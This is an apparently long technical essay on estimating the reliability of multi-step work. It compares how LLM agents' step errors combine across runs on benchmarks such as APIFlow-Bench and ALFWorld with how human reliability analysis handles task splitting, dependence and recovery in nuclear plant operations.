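A count gives the same probability to every run of a task, but a user who has just received a result would like to know whether *this* run succeeded. One could estimate that by combining the agent's confidence at each step, in any of several ways. Suppose that an agent is 95 percent confident in ten steps and 60 percent confident in one step near the middle. Multiplying gives 36 percent. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers three other rules, which take the lowest confidence (60 percent here), the average (92 percent), or the confidence at the last step (95 percent). The series rule gives the product if the steps are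 independent and the lowest value if they are completely dependent.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, learn the rule from data instead. They record the probability the model assigned to each word or part of a word it wrote, and summarize each run in 48 features. These describe the first and last steps, how steady the probabilities were within each step, how they changed from one step to the next, and how long the run was. A logistic model then turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of success. The method resembles SLIM, except that the weights come from runs with known outcomes rather than from a panel of experts.

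On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average gap between the agents' stated confidence and their actual success rate was 45 percentage points. The new method reduced this gap to 10 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, an even harder set, it reduced the gap from 66 points to 3. But a predictor that gave every run the average success rate would also have almost no gap, so a more demanding test is how often the method ranks a successful run above a failed one. On GPQA it did so 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for stated confidence and 50 percent for guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam it did so 64 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for stated confidence, so there the method mostly corrected overconfidence and did little to identify successful runs.

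Zhang and colleagues compared their method with averages over steps but not with the product, so their results do not show how much worse multiplication would have been. The learned weights carried over poorly to some other kinds of task. When they trained the model on simple factual questions and applied it to GPQA, the gap was 30 points. Training on seven sets of questions together worked better. The gap was then 12 points on GAIA, a held-out test of planning and tool use, which was slightly smaller than when they trained on GAIA itself. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, a paper from September 2026, uses this method as a baseline for predictions based on the model's internal representations.

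Rankings of this kind can also make a predictor look better than it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites pooled data in which almost every comparison is between runs of different tasks, so a predictor can score well by recognizing which tasks are hard. In the same data, predictions made early in a run were close to chance when comparing runs of the same task. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar finding, that an agent's uncertainty predicts the outcome only when the run is nearly complete. A prediction made at that point can still help decide which finished programs a person should check, but it may come too late to stop a payment.

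## What happens when human tasks are split more finely

Under Ord's half-life model, a task has the same chance of success however finely an analyst splits it, but estimates of human error can change with the split. In a European study of the 1980s, teams of analysts examined the same work at the same nuclear plant, and some that split it more finely got lower human error probabilities. In a simulated power failure from 2018, treating every step as essential would give an estimate 24 times as high as averaging the steps. A finer split usually raises the estimate if the extra pieces are things the crew must get right, and lowers it if they are extra chances to catch a mistake.

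### The Ispra study

The Joint Research Centre of the European Commission ran the Human Factors Reliability Benchmark Exercise to find out why the results of human reliability analysis vary and which approaches work best. Analysts usually call it the Ispra study, after the Italian town where the centre is located. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, representing industry, utilities, licensing bodies and research institutes (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*).

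The teams analyzed two tasks involving the systems that supply water to the steam generators of a German reactor. In the routine task, staff followed written procedures to test and maintain equipment. The teams had to estimate how likely the staff were to cause a failure, leave one undiscovered or disturb the running plant. In the emergency task, the plant lost outside power and the reactor shut down. The operators had 40 minutes to work out what was wrong and respond before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level.

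The organizers handled the routine task in three phases (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008, *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*). In the first, each team worked in its own way from the same materials, which included the procedures, a description of the control panels and a video of people performing the tasks. Most teams used THERP or SLIM, and one or two teams tried each of the other methods, such as HEART. The results were almost impossible to compare because the teams had split the task differently or concentrated on different subtasks.

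For the second phase, the organizers removed differences in the teams' assumptions and limited the analysis to two HFEs: failing to detect a faulty check valve (a one-way valve) and leaving venting valves open after the test. They also told every team to use THERP and SLIM. The HEPs still varied widely. Poucet attributed this to differences in how the teams interpreted the events, how finely they split them, which actions they considered necessary, and how they treated recovery and dependence.

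In the third phase, the organizers did everything except the quantification. They chose one HFE, the failure to notice that the check valve's side port had not closed, split it into tasks and gave every team the same event tree. The spread of the estimates narrowed but was still considerable. Teams looked up the same error in different THERP tables, or picked different lines from the same table.

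Boring and colleagues report that many of the human error probabilities differed by several orders of magnitude even without the differences in modeling. Teams using THERP agreed with one another most closely. THERP and SLIM also gave similar results, but some teams had used THERP to calibrate SLIM, so this similarity is poor evidence for either method. The study compared single figures without their uncertainty ranges, which may exaggerate the disagreement. If two analysts each give their estimate an error factor of 10, the ranges overlap unless the estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

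Boring (2014), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, credits the common event tree with resolving much of the variability between analysts. This may overstate the tree's effect, because the third phase also replaced two human failure events with a single, narrower one. The tree also could not show which team was right, because the study, unlike some later benchmarks, did not measure how often real staff made these errors.

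The organizers let the teams split and quantify the emergency task however they liked. Many used HCR, the forerunner of the HCR/ORE time curve, because the operators had so much to diagnose. HCR's results varied more than THERP's. With a time curve, analysts don't have to split the diagnosis, but they can still disagree because the result is very sensitive to their estimate of how long crews need. With HCR/ORE's lognormal curve and a spread of 0.28, crews with 40 minutes available would be late 0.02 percent of the time if the median crew needed 15 minutes, and 4.7 percent of the time if it needed 25.

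### Why finer splitting lowered the estimates

Boring and Joe attribute the unrealistically low HEPs to teams that split the work finely but did not account well for dependence between the pieces. Under the series rule, every additional step adds to the chance of failure, but splitting can lower the estimate when failure requires more than one mistake, as it probably did for the HFEs in the second phase. For example, a faulty valve goes undetected only if the staff miss every sign of it, and a venting valve stays open only if somebody forgets it and nobody notices afterwards.

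Suppose that the staff have three chances to notice the open side port: a flow reading, a later pressure reading and a supervisor's review. One analyst might treat detection as a single task with an HEP of 0.05. Another might split it into three tasks and give each an HEP of 0.05. If the three are independent, the combined HEP is 0.05³ = 0.000125, which is 400 times lower than the first analyst's estimate. With THERP's moderate dependence between each chance and the next, it is 0.0017, and with high dependence it is 0.014. The second analyst is right to list three chances, and the estimate that assumes independence is too low only if whatever hid the fault from the first person, such as a misleading gauge, also hides it from the others.

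Boring describes both directions using fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes. If an analyst enters a string of small tasks as though each were an HFE, the estimate falls at an AND gate, where the parallel rule applies, and rises at an OR gate, where the series rule applies.

The most detailed analyses at Ispra also tended to omit the most important errors, even though they included details that nobody could properly infer from the documents. These omissions could have lowered the estimates, because an error that the analyst doesn't list adds nothing to the total.

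Poucet nevertheless concluded that the processes for splitting and modeling tasks were mature. Boring and colleagues object that these processes were among the greatest sources of variability in his study, and that the study produced no way to improve them.

### Twenty-five steps in a blackout

In 2018, Boring and colleagues simulated a power failure in which a plant loses first the electric grid, then its diesel generators and finally its batteries. The two human failure events, failing to prepare the plant for shutdown and failing to start backup power, belong to the first two stages and cover about 25 steps each. For every step, software combined a basic human error probability with SPAR-H's multipliers for the conditions at that moment. The probabilities were higher in the second stage because the crew had less time and the situation was more complex. The calculation did not include dependence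 between steps or problems that an early error might cause later.

The table gives their three candidates for each HFE's overall figure. The last column instead applies the series rule to 25 independent steps, each with the mean HEP.

| Stage | Highest step | Median step | Mean step | All 25 steps must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the grid | 0.002773 | 0.002773 | 0.002772 | 0.067 |
| Loss of the diesel generators | 0.004118 | 0.004066 | 0.004065 | 0.097 |

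It hardly matters which of the three candidates an analyst uses, since the steps in each stage had nearly the same HEP.

The series figure of 0.067 rests on three pessimistic assumptions: every step is essential, errors are independent, and the crew corrects none of them. The figure would be 0.034 if the crew corrected half of its errors and 0.0069 if it corrected nine in ten.

Using the mean requires much stronger assumptions in the other direction. If every step is essential and nobody corrects an error, the whole action must fail at least as often as its least reliable step, however the steps depend on one another. The mean can't be higher than that step's failure rate, and is usually lower. For 0.0028 to be correct with independent errors, the crew would have to correct about 24 errors in 25, or only about one step in 25 could matter. Boring and colleagues say that some errors in a task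 have consequences and others have none, so this is possible, but they don't identify which steps matter.

The mean also misrepresents the effect of task length. If the crew had to perform 250 steps like these instead of 25, the mean would still be 0.0028. Adding 25 very easy steps, with an HEP of 0.0001 each, to the original 25 would lower the mean to 0.0014, even though the crew would have more opportunities to fail.

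Boring and colleagues wanted figures comparable to those of human analysts. They concede, however, that analysts may not be the best benchmark, since they often disagree with one another and even with themselves, and that checking the simulation against empirical data may be more fruitful.

### Rates for actions and rates for steps

Herberger and Boring (2016) explain in *Simulated Human Error Probability and Its Application to Dynamic Human Failure Events* that human reliability analysis methods usually give a human error probability for an overall task, while a simulation needs one for each subtask. Analysts cannot use the task's probability for each subtask. If a bus breaks down on one trip in 100 and a trip has 25 stops, the chance that it breaks down between any one stop and the next is about 1 in 2,500, not 1 in 100.

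In SPAR-H, an HFE that involves both diagnosis and action starts with an HEP of 0.011. If an analyst splits it into five parts and starts each at 0.011, the series rule gives 0.054, and with 25 parts it gives 0.24. To leave the original estimate unchanged, each of the 25 parts would need an HEP of about 0.00044. Boring warns that SPAR-H is particularly likely to produce spurious HEPs when the HFE is the wrong size.

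How finely a task should be split isn't entirely clear. SPAR-H's nominal HEP for action comes from simple acts such as pressing a button, but the analyst applies it to events that may contain dozens of such acts. The choice of multipliers also depends on task size. A crew with 20 minutes for a response that takes 19 is short of time, but an analyst looking only at one 30-second step could rate the time as ample.

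Boring proposes splitting the action to find the errors, then putting it back together before estimating the HEP. The analyst breaks the work down until concrete opportunities for error are visible, and notes how the crew could recover from each. The analyst then drops tasks that could not affect a safety system, groups all the tasks related to one hardware system or one safety outcome into a single HFE, and only then applies a method such as SPAR-H. This avoids using a whole-action rate for each step, but the analyst can no longer calculate, as with THERP, how much one better gauge would reduce the total.

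Analysts still have to decide which subtasks to group. Boring and Joe would allow subtasks to share a human failure event (HFE) if they are logically related, involve the same people and equipment, and do not hide a dependence that the analyst needs to consider. They also describe the NRC's advice for cases where the size of the HFE changes the result considerably. If an analyst could define a failure either for single components or for a whole train (one complete set of equipment that can perform a safety function), the NRC recommends the definition that gives the more pessimistic result. This is a sensible precaution for a safety case, but it does not make the estimate more accurate.

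### How the dependence model changed scale

In THERP, dependence links subtasks within one action, typically ones that the same crew performs close together in time with little new information in between. According to Boring and Joe, dependence also helped analysts identify where an action ended. When the next task was unrelated to the earlier ones, the HFE was complete. Two HFEs defined this way should therefore be independent.

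When the boundaries between human failure events follow the hardware instead, two events can easily involve the same crew, the same procedure and the same mistaken belief. Many analysts account for this with formulas borrowed from THERP. *Dependency Analysis Within Human Failure Events for Nuclear Power Plant* (Nishiono, Ramos and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works in SPAR-H. The analyst considers whether the two actions share a crew and a location, how close together they are in time, and whether the crew receives additional cues in between. If the same crew acts soon afterwards in the same place with no new cues, the analyst treats the dependence as complete. If a different crew acts much later in a different place with new cues, the analyst assumes independence.

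Formulas that suit neighboring switches are now used to link events that may each contain a diagnosis and dozens of steps, a practice Boring and Joe call a misapplication. If two human failure events each have a human error probability of 0.001, the probability that both occur is 0.000001 if they are independent. At low dependence, the next level up, it is 0.000051, about fifty times higher. That increase may be reasonable for two switches on the same panel, but it needs separate evidence for two actions hours apart. Nishiono and colleagues say the formula could benefit from further investigation, and they note that complete dependence implies a crew with no other resources to help it succeed at the second action.

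Assuming that human failure events are independent would often be worse, because a crew that has misunderstood the plant during one action may well still misunderstand it during the next. Hamza notes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that even the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* did not treat human failures as independent, since doing so can produce unrealistically small human error probabilities. The dispute is about how large the correction for dependence should be and what to base it on.

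*A Dynamic Approach to Modeling Dependence Between Human Failure Events* attributes dependence between two human failures to the performance shaping factors they share, and rejects the idea that one error simply leads to another. Phoenix, a method from the University of California, Los Angeles, applies this idea using a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditions and failures with a probability for every link. Suppose that a procedure is misleading in one accident out of ten, and that a crew using it must perform two actions. Each action fails with a probability of 0.1 if the procedure is misleading and 0.001 if it is not, so the average probability of failure is 0.011. If the first action fails, there is a 92 percent chance that the procedure is misleading. The probability that the second action fails then rises to 0.092, even though the first failure has no effect on the second action.

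For an average HEP of 0.011, this result lies between THERP's low and moderate levels of dependence, but a reviewer can see how it was derived. If the two actions use different procedures, the link between them disappears, however poor the first procedure is. However, someone has to supply a probability for every link.

Hamza would divide each human failure event (HFE) into the failure modes of the IDHEAS methods, such as a failure of understanding or of execution, and connect only the parts that share a cause. Current methods treat each HFE as a single block and raise or lower its human error probability as a whole. With Hamza's approach, a shared misunderstanding could make a second misdiagnosis more likely without also making the crew more likely to turn the wrong switch.

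### A floor for joint HEPs

The joint HEP of several human failures is the probability that they all occur in the same accident sequence. It can become extremely small even when the analyst allows for dependence. For example, three HFEs that each have an HEP of 0.001, with low dependence between each one and the next, have a joint HEP of 0.0000026.

In *Good Practices for Implementing HRA* (NUREG-1792), the NRC suggested a minimum joint human error probability of about 0.00001 unless the analyst can justify a lower one. In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) quote the reasoning that analysts can rarely rule out causes they do not usually model, "even a heart attack". Some later guidance lowered the minimum to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues think the original figure may have been meant only to prompt analysts to look for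 overlooked dependence, but many have treated it as an absolute limit.

Supporters of a floor worry partly about excessive splitting. Risk software discards combinations of failures that fall below a cutoff, so an important combination can disappear before a reviewer sees it if an analyst has split the actions too finely or assumed independence without good reason. A floor keeps such combinations visible and gives some protection against the large differences in how well analysts handle dependence.

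Real accidents are another reason to distrust the tiny probabilities that come from multiplying many small ones together. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved between six and twelve individually insignificant failures. Risk models leave out many of the causes, such as poor leadership in the control room, known faults that nobody has repaired, or a simulator that behaves differently from the plant.

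The HEPs are also averages over crews and times of day. Suppose that one crew in twenty is exhausted and fails at each of three actions 10 percent of the time, while the other crews fail 0.1 percent of the time. The average HEP is 0.006, and cubing it gives a joint HEP of 0.0000002. The true joint HEP is 0.00005, about 240 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the exhausted crew. Even a minimum joint HEP of 0.00001 would be too low in this example.

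Presley and colleagues accept that these concerns are valid but object to applying a floor everywhere. They give an example of double counting. Suppose an accident causes damage if the crew fails at actions 1, 2 and 3, or at actions 1, 2 and 4. If both joint HEPs are below 0.00001 and the analyst raises each to that value, the total is 0.00002. But if the floor mainly represents the chance that an operator has a heart attack, one heart attack would defeat both sets of actions, so the total should still be 0.00001. Adding the two joint HEPs as if they were separate events counts the heart attack twice, and with fifty such combinations it could be counted fifty times.

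A floor can also make different situations look equally dangerous. A crew with five chances to recover may get the same joint HEP as one with two. Once an estimate is at the floor, better training or another alarm does not lower it, so the analysis gives managers no reason to make those improvements. For some plants, a floor also greatly increases the software's running time, because the software has to keep many combinations it would otherwise discard.

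Presley and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the floor out of the main risk model and using it as a test. The analyst first sets the HEPs very high to find every combination of human failures that could matter, then calculates their joint HEPs, treating dependence consistently, and finally repeats the calculation with a floor of 0.00001 or 0.000001. Presley and colleagues admit that neither value has a particular technical basis and suggest that a higher one might suit very severe earthquakes.

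If the plant still meets its safety criteria with the floor in place, the analyst records the result and stops. Otherwise, the analyst identifies the accidents responsible and works out, for each one, when new cues would appear, whether a fresh shift or an outside team would look at the problem, and what could mislead everyone involved at once.

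## Whether an agent's errors are independent across a run

Analysts who study nuclear plants have to rely on judgment to estimate how strongly a crew's errors depend on one another, because they can't put a thousand crews through the same accident. But researchers can run an agent as often as they can afford. To check whether its errors are independent, they can test it on each part of a task separately, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with the share of complete runs that succeed.

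### Twenty subtasks in one simulated world

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 19 models. Each task starts with a failed request to a web API, an interface that lets programs request data from one another. In one task, a nightly data transfer stops because its access token, a temporary digital pass, has expired. The error message gives the address for a new token. The agent has to get the token, fetch the current reading from the right place, and report its value and reference number.

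A computer-generated "world" contains up to 20 such subtasks, each built on the state the previous one left. Every model attempted 241 single subtasks and 226 chains of two to 20 subtasks, five times each. A run passes only if it leaves the simulated system in the correct state and its final answer matches the reference in every field.

GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the single subtasks and 72.7 percent of the 20-subtask chains. If its errors were independent and all 20 subtasks in a chain had to succeed, it would have passed about 0.949²⁰ = 35 percent of the chains.

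Eleven worlds have chains of the full 20 subtasks. In two of them no model ever passed the full chain, so Wan and colleagues also report results for the other nine, which they call clean. For these nine, they predicted how often each model would pass if its errors were independent by multiplying its success rates on the subtasks of each world. The average prediction was 41.4 percent, but the models actually passed 74.4 percent. (GPT-5.5 alone passed 88.9 percent.) For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84 percent, so the gap grew as the chains got longer. Given the overall success rate of 92.9 percent on single subtasks, the models passed the 20-subtask chains about as often as they would have passed chains of four independent subtasks.

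One of two explanations Wan and colleagues offer is that the grader does not recheck every step. The agent receives a single overall goal, and the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later subtasks depend on. The chains were designed to have few such dependencies. The median successful run on the clean 20-subtask chains used 14 calls, so a typical successful agent cannot have carried out all 20 subtasks one by one. In that case, multiplying 20 success rates is the wrong calculation even if errors are independent.

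Leaving out two worlds probably widens the gap. The grader checks intermediate steps most strictly in those worlds, including some steps that the agent's instructions do not mention. A reference solution passes, so the chains are solvable, but Wan and colleagues do not establish whether the models failed because of the missing instructions or because the work was too hard. With those worlds included, the models passed 60.9 percent of the 20-subtask chains.

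Their other explanation is that a model's successes within a world are correlated, since a model that can handle the early subtasks can usually handle the later ones. The failures were clustered too. Of the 219 failed runs on the clean 20-subtask chains, 169 (77 percent) left the system in the correct state and failed only on the final answer, for example because a value was wrong or a field was missing. All but two of those 169 came from two worlds, in which the 19 models together passed 4 percent and 18 percent of their runs. In the other seven worlds they passed about 92 percent, almost exactly their success rate on single subtasks. No single error rate per step could describe all nine worlds, because chain length barely lowered the success rate in seven of them, while nearly every run in the other two failed on the final answer.

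The bunching also makes the size of the gap uncertain. The 1,045 runs on 20-subtask chains covered only eleven worlds, and runs in the same world tend to end the same way. The 90 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.5's success rate is 45.5 to 90.9 percent. The 35 percent predicted by assuming independence is below that interval, so it is very likely too low for these chains. But replacing one easy world with another like the two difficult ones would have lowered the pooled success rate by about nine points.

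### Why an average error rate misleads

Suppose that half of an agent's runs never contain an error, while in the other half each step fails 10 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is 0.95. Over 20 steps, multiplication predicts that 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent of runs will be free of errors. The true figure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.56

or 56 percent. Averaging makes it look as though every run were moderately risky, when in fact the errors all fall in the same half of the runs.

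The series rule also gives 56 percent if the analyst takes each step's error rate only from runs that are still free of errors. Here that rate falls from 5 percent at the first step to 1.2 percent at the twentieth because the error-prone runs drop out, not because the agent improves. The same can happen in the pooled data behind Ord's half-life model.

When steps differ in risk, multiplying the average success rate goes badly wrong only if the risky steps are concentrated in particular runs. If every run had ten steps that never failed and ten that each failed 10 percent of the time, the average would again be 0.95. Multiplying it over the twenty steps would give 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent, close to the true figure of 0.9¹⁰ = 35 percent.

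Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together in APIFlow-Bench, much as they do on τ-bench. GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest of the 19 models, passed all five attempts on 42 percent of the tasks. It would have done so on 15 percent if each attempt had succeeded independently at the model's average rate of 68.5 percent.

### Counting the same steps both ways

The API chains can't show how much of their gap comes from lenient grading. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, avoided that problem by judging every step of complete runs and using the same judgments for both figures. Their agent, based on the open model Qwen3.5-9B, did chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household, in runs of up to 50 steps. A planner built into the simulation can calculate how many steps remain from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if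 it did not increase that number.

| Steps | No wrong step, predicted from average step rates | No wrong step, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 13.9% | 27.4% |

Multiplication was again too pessimistic, by a factor of about 1.3 over 20 steps and 2 over 50.

Part of this could arise because some games are harder than others. To remove that effect, Lin and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same game. The correlation between success at a step and having made no earlier errors was only 0.035, but it rose to 0.395 when they counted a step as correct only if it made progress toward the goal. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.021 under the first definition, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.265 under the second. An analyst therefore has to define an error before estimating how dependent errors are. In their survey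 of long tasks, Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over many steps.

Sharing a conversation seems to create little dependence between errors if the steps are unrelated. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or separately. The correlation between errors was close to zero in three of the four conditions. It was 0.089 in the fourth, which used mathematics problems in a shared conversation. In the household, by contrast, each action changes what the agent can see and do next.

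The question chains also show a risk in multiplying an agent's *stated* confidence across steps. In the condition with correlated errors, the model's overconfidence shifted the result by 0.47, while dependence shifted it by only 0.05, so correcting for dependence would have helped little without first correcting the confidence figures.

### When one error leads to another

Errors can cluster because a task is hard for the model from the start, or because an early error causes later ones. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test for the second cause. They gave models a list that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total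 was already wrong, so one error did not make every later turn count as wrong.

The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have taken 69 turns to make a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

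Longer conversations also contained more mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. Larger models lost less, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even for those three models.

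This is strong evidence that the errors caused the fall, because the experimenters chose where to put them. A hard list of words cannot explain it. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training a model to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before answering, resisted this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and the software deleted old reasoning from the conversation, so earlier errors were less likely to affect later answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced it considerably, but this works only if the task does not depend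 on earlier turns.

Most agents' work is very different from adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues also went through other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent tests, looking for agents that kept repeating a mistake. They judged that 20 percent of failures in GAIA, 33 percent in WebShop and 48 percent in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. An agent may repeat a mistake because it lacked the knowledge to avoid it in the first place, so these shares probably overestimate how often one error caused the next.

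Newer models still seem to have this problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 open and proprietary models on eight kinds of reasoning task. Failed attempts in the conversation lowered performance by 10 to 20 percent, and the new errors had a similar structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking removed the effect. This makes it doubtful that reasoning solves the problem in general. The thinking models in the earlier experiment could ignore their old totals and add up the numbers again, whereas a failed solution may suggest a wrong approach to the problem.

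*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 50 attempts at each spatial reasoning problem. After two wrong answers earlier in the conversation, a model's accuracy on a problem was sometimes only loosely related to its accuracy without them. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first two at least, a high success rate from a clean start is no guarantee that the model will cope once something has gone wrong. (These correlations do not show how far accuracy fell.)

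An error can also persist without causing any new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without thinking mode, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without interference, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number by ten, around the hundredth record, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each new record, the model returned to the correct numbering within two steps.

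If every line with a wrong number counts as an error, each of Serval's runs has about a hundred errors, all completely dependent. Under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used for running totals, each run has one error, the one Serval inserted, because the model correctly added 1 every time. Someone who needs correct invoice numbers should use the first count. It would be a mistake to combine an error rate from one count with a degree of dependence from the other.

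### Does correlation make long runs fail more?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal and colleagues argue that positively correlated errors make success fall *faster* with length than the product of the step success rates. A confused agent, they reason, tends to stay confused. They let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and ρε² the covariance between the errors at any two steps. The number of errors in T steps then has the variance

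Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε²

From this they conclude that

P(no errors) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

so that a larger ρ means a smaller chance of a clean run.

The variance is correct, but the inequality does not follow from it. Correlation leaves the average number of errors at εT but spreads runs more widely around it, so more runs have many errors and normally more have none. The mixture of good and bad runs described earlier is a counterexample. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 1 and T = 20, the formula gives an upper limit of 23 percent for the share of runs without errors, but the true share is 56 percent.

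For two steps with fixed error rates, positive dependence always makes it more likely that both succeed. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, both succeed 90.25 percent of the time when the steps are independent and 95 percent when they are completely dependent. With three or more steps, positive correlation between every pair does not quite guarantee that multiplying the success rates underestimates the chance that all the steps succeed. It does underestimate that chance if, at every step after the first, runs without an error so far are more likely than average to succeed at that step.

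The data in *Beyond pass@1* do not show a faster fall either. Even if long tasks are only four times as long as short ones, as Khanal and colleagues assumed, eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than the product predicts. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse, the latter by two points. With a ratio of six, the lowest that the study's definitions allow, all ten models did better than predicted. The medium tasks fit the claim better, since six models did worse on them than predicted. But that prediction treats a medium task as twice as long as a short one, and a medium task can take up to 30 minutes.

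Khanal and colleagues also see a sign of correlated errors in runs that ended before the agent had finished the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1 percent on short tasks to 25 percent on the longest. A simpler reading is that long tasks are harder from the beginning, since no earlier subtask could have caused these failures.

Their remark about the confused agent is still sensible. It describes a chance of error that rises after an error, which is different from a correlation between steps whose average error rates stay fixed. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of an error at each of 20 steps until it makes its first one. In one version, the chance stays at 1 percent afterward. In the other, it rises to 20 percent for every remaining step.

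| | Errors have no effect | After an error, the chance is 20% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate per step | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Clean runs predicted from that average | 82% | 58% |
| Clean runs in fact | 82% | 82% |
| Runs with at most two errors | 99.9% | 90% |

The share of error-free runs is the same in both versions, because the higher hazard begins only after a run's first error. So if a single error ruins the task, self-conditioning does not lower the chance of success. But it raises the average error rate, which makes the multiplied estimate too pessimistic.

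If the task can survive two errors, however, failures rise from 0.1 percent of runs to 10 percent, because an error that the agent could have survived now makes others more likely. Self-conditioning can thus make an agent much less reliable than its early steps suggest, even while the product of its average step success rates understates how often it finishes without an error. To judge how correlated errors affect reliability, an analyst also needs to know whether the task tolerates errors.

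*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates this kind of rise. When an agent took a step off the usual path to a solution, its next step was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too. Such a step is not always a mistake, and the run can still succeed. But the further an agent strayed, the less likely it was to recover.

The hazard can also rise simply because a run has gone on longer. In the ledger task, the model also had to notice when a record had appeared before. In runs with no such error so far, the chance of one was 0.0019 per step over the first 200 steps and 0.011 over the next 200. Serval traces the increase to repeats of much earlier records and to more false alarms about new ones. The model missed repeats from 5 or 40 records back no more often late in the run than early on.

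An analyst who measured only the first 200 steps would find that about 69 percent of runs had no such error. Assuming a constant hazard, the analyst would predict 0.69², or about 47 percent, for all 400. The measured rates for the two halves give only 7 percent. Multiplication is far too optimistic here because the later steps are harder than the ones used to estimate the error rate.

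## Whether errors are caught before they matter

Some errors do no harm because somebody corrects them in time, and others do no harm even if nobody corrects them. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarizes cockpit observations from more than 4,500 ordinary airline flights. Crews made about three errors per flight, and one flight in five had none. About a quarter of the errors led to another error or put the aircraft in a less safe state, such as the wrong altitude. Crews missed or ignored about 45 percent of their errors, so at least a fifth of all errors went uncorrected but had neither consequence.

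Wang and colleagues define an error as a deviation in state and a failure as a violation of what the task requires. An agent can correct many errors before they become failures, but if it discloses confidential data, it has already failed, whatever it does next.

How often people make an error is a poor guide to how often it causes trouble. In the cockpit data, procedural errors, such as a missed checklist item, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of those with consequences. Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of all errors but three quarters of those with consequences. By these figures, more than half of the handling errors had consequences, compared with about one in eight procedural errors.

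Critics of decomposition can object that a step's error rate doesn't measure how much the step contributes to failure. An analyst also has to estimate how likely each error is to be corrected, whereas a count of failed runs already accounts for corrections. But the count doesn't show where the corrections happen. Suppose one agent makes an error in 10 percent of its runs and never notices, while another makes one in 50 percent and corrects four out of five because the software returns a clear error message. Both fail in 10 percent of runs. If an update removes the message, the second agent's failure rate could rise to 50 percent, and nobody could have predicted that from the two counts.

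### How often operators correct their errors

Boring and colleagues want analysts to pair each recovery with the error it can correct, and simulator records show how much this matters. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*, examined 223 training sessions of South Korean nuclear operators. They found 140 errors that could have affected safety, of which the crews corrected 47, or 34 percent. A colleague started 32 of the corrections and the person who had made the error started 15. A written procedure prompted 23 of them, and an alarm or indicator only five. The rates differed greatly between kinds of error:

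| Error | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Skipping a check of an alarm or indicator | 3 of 3 |
| Failing to operate a simple control | 8 of 11 |
| Failing to tell a colleague to operate a control | 13 of 36 |
| Misdiagnosing the problem | 2 of 8 |
| Misjudging a trend | 1 of 7 |
| Failing to move to the right procedure or step | 0 of 7 |

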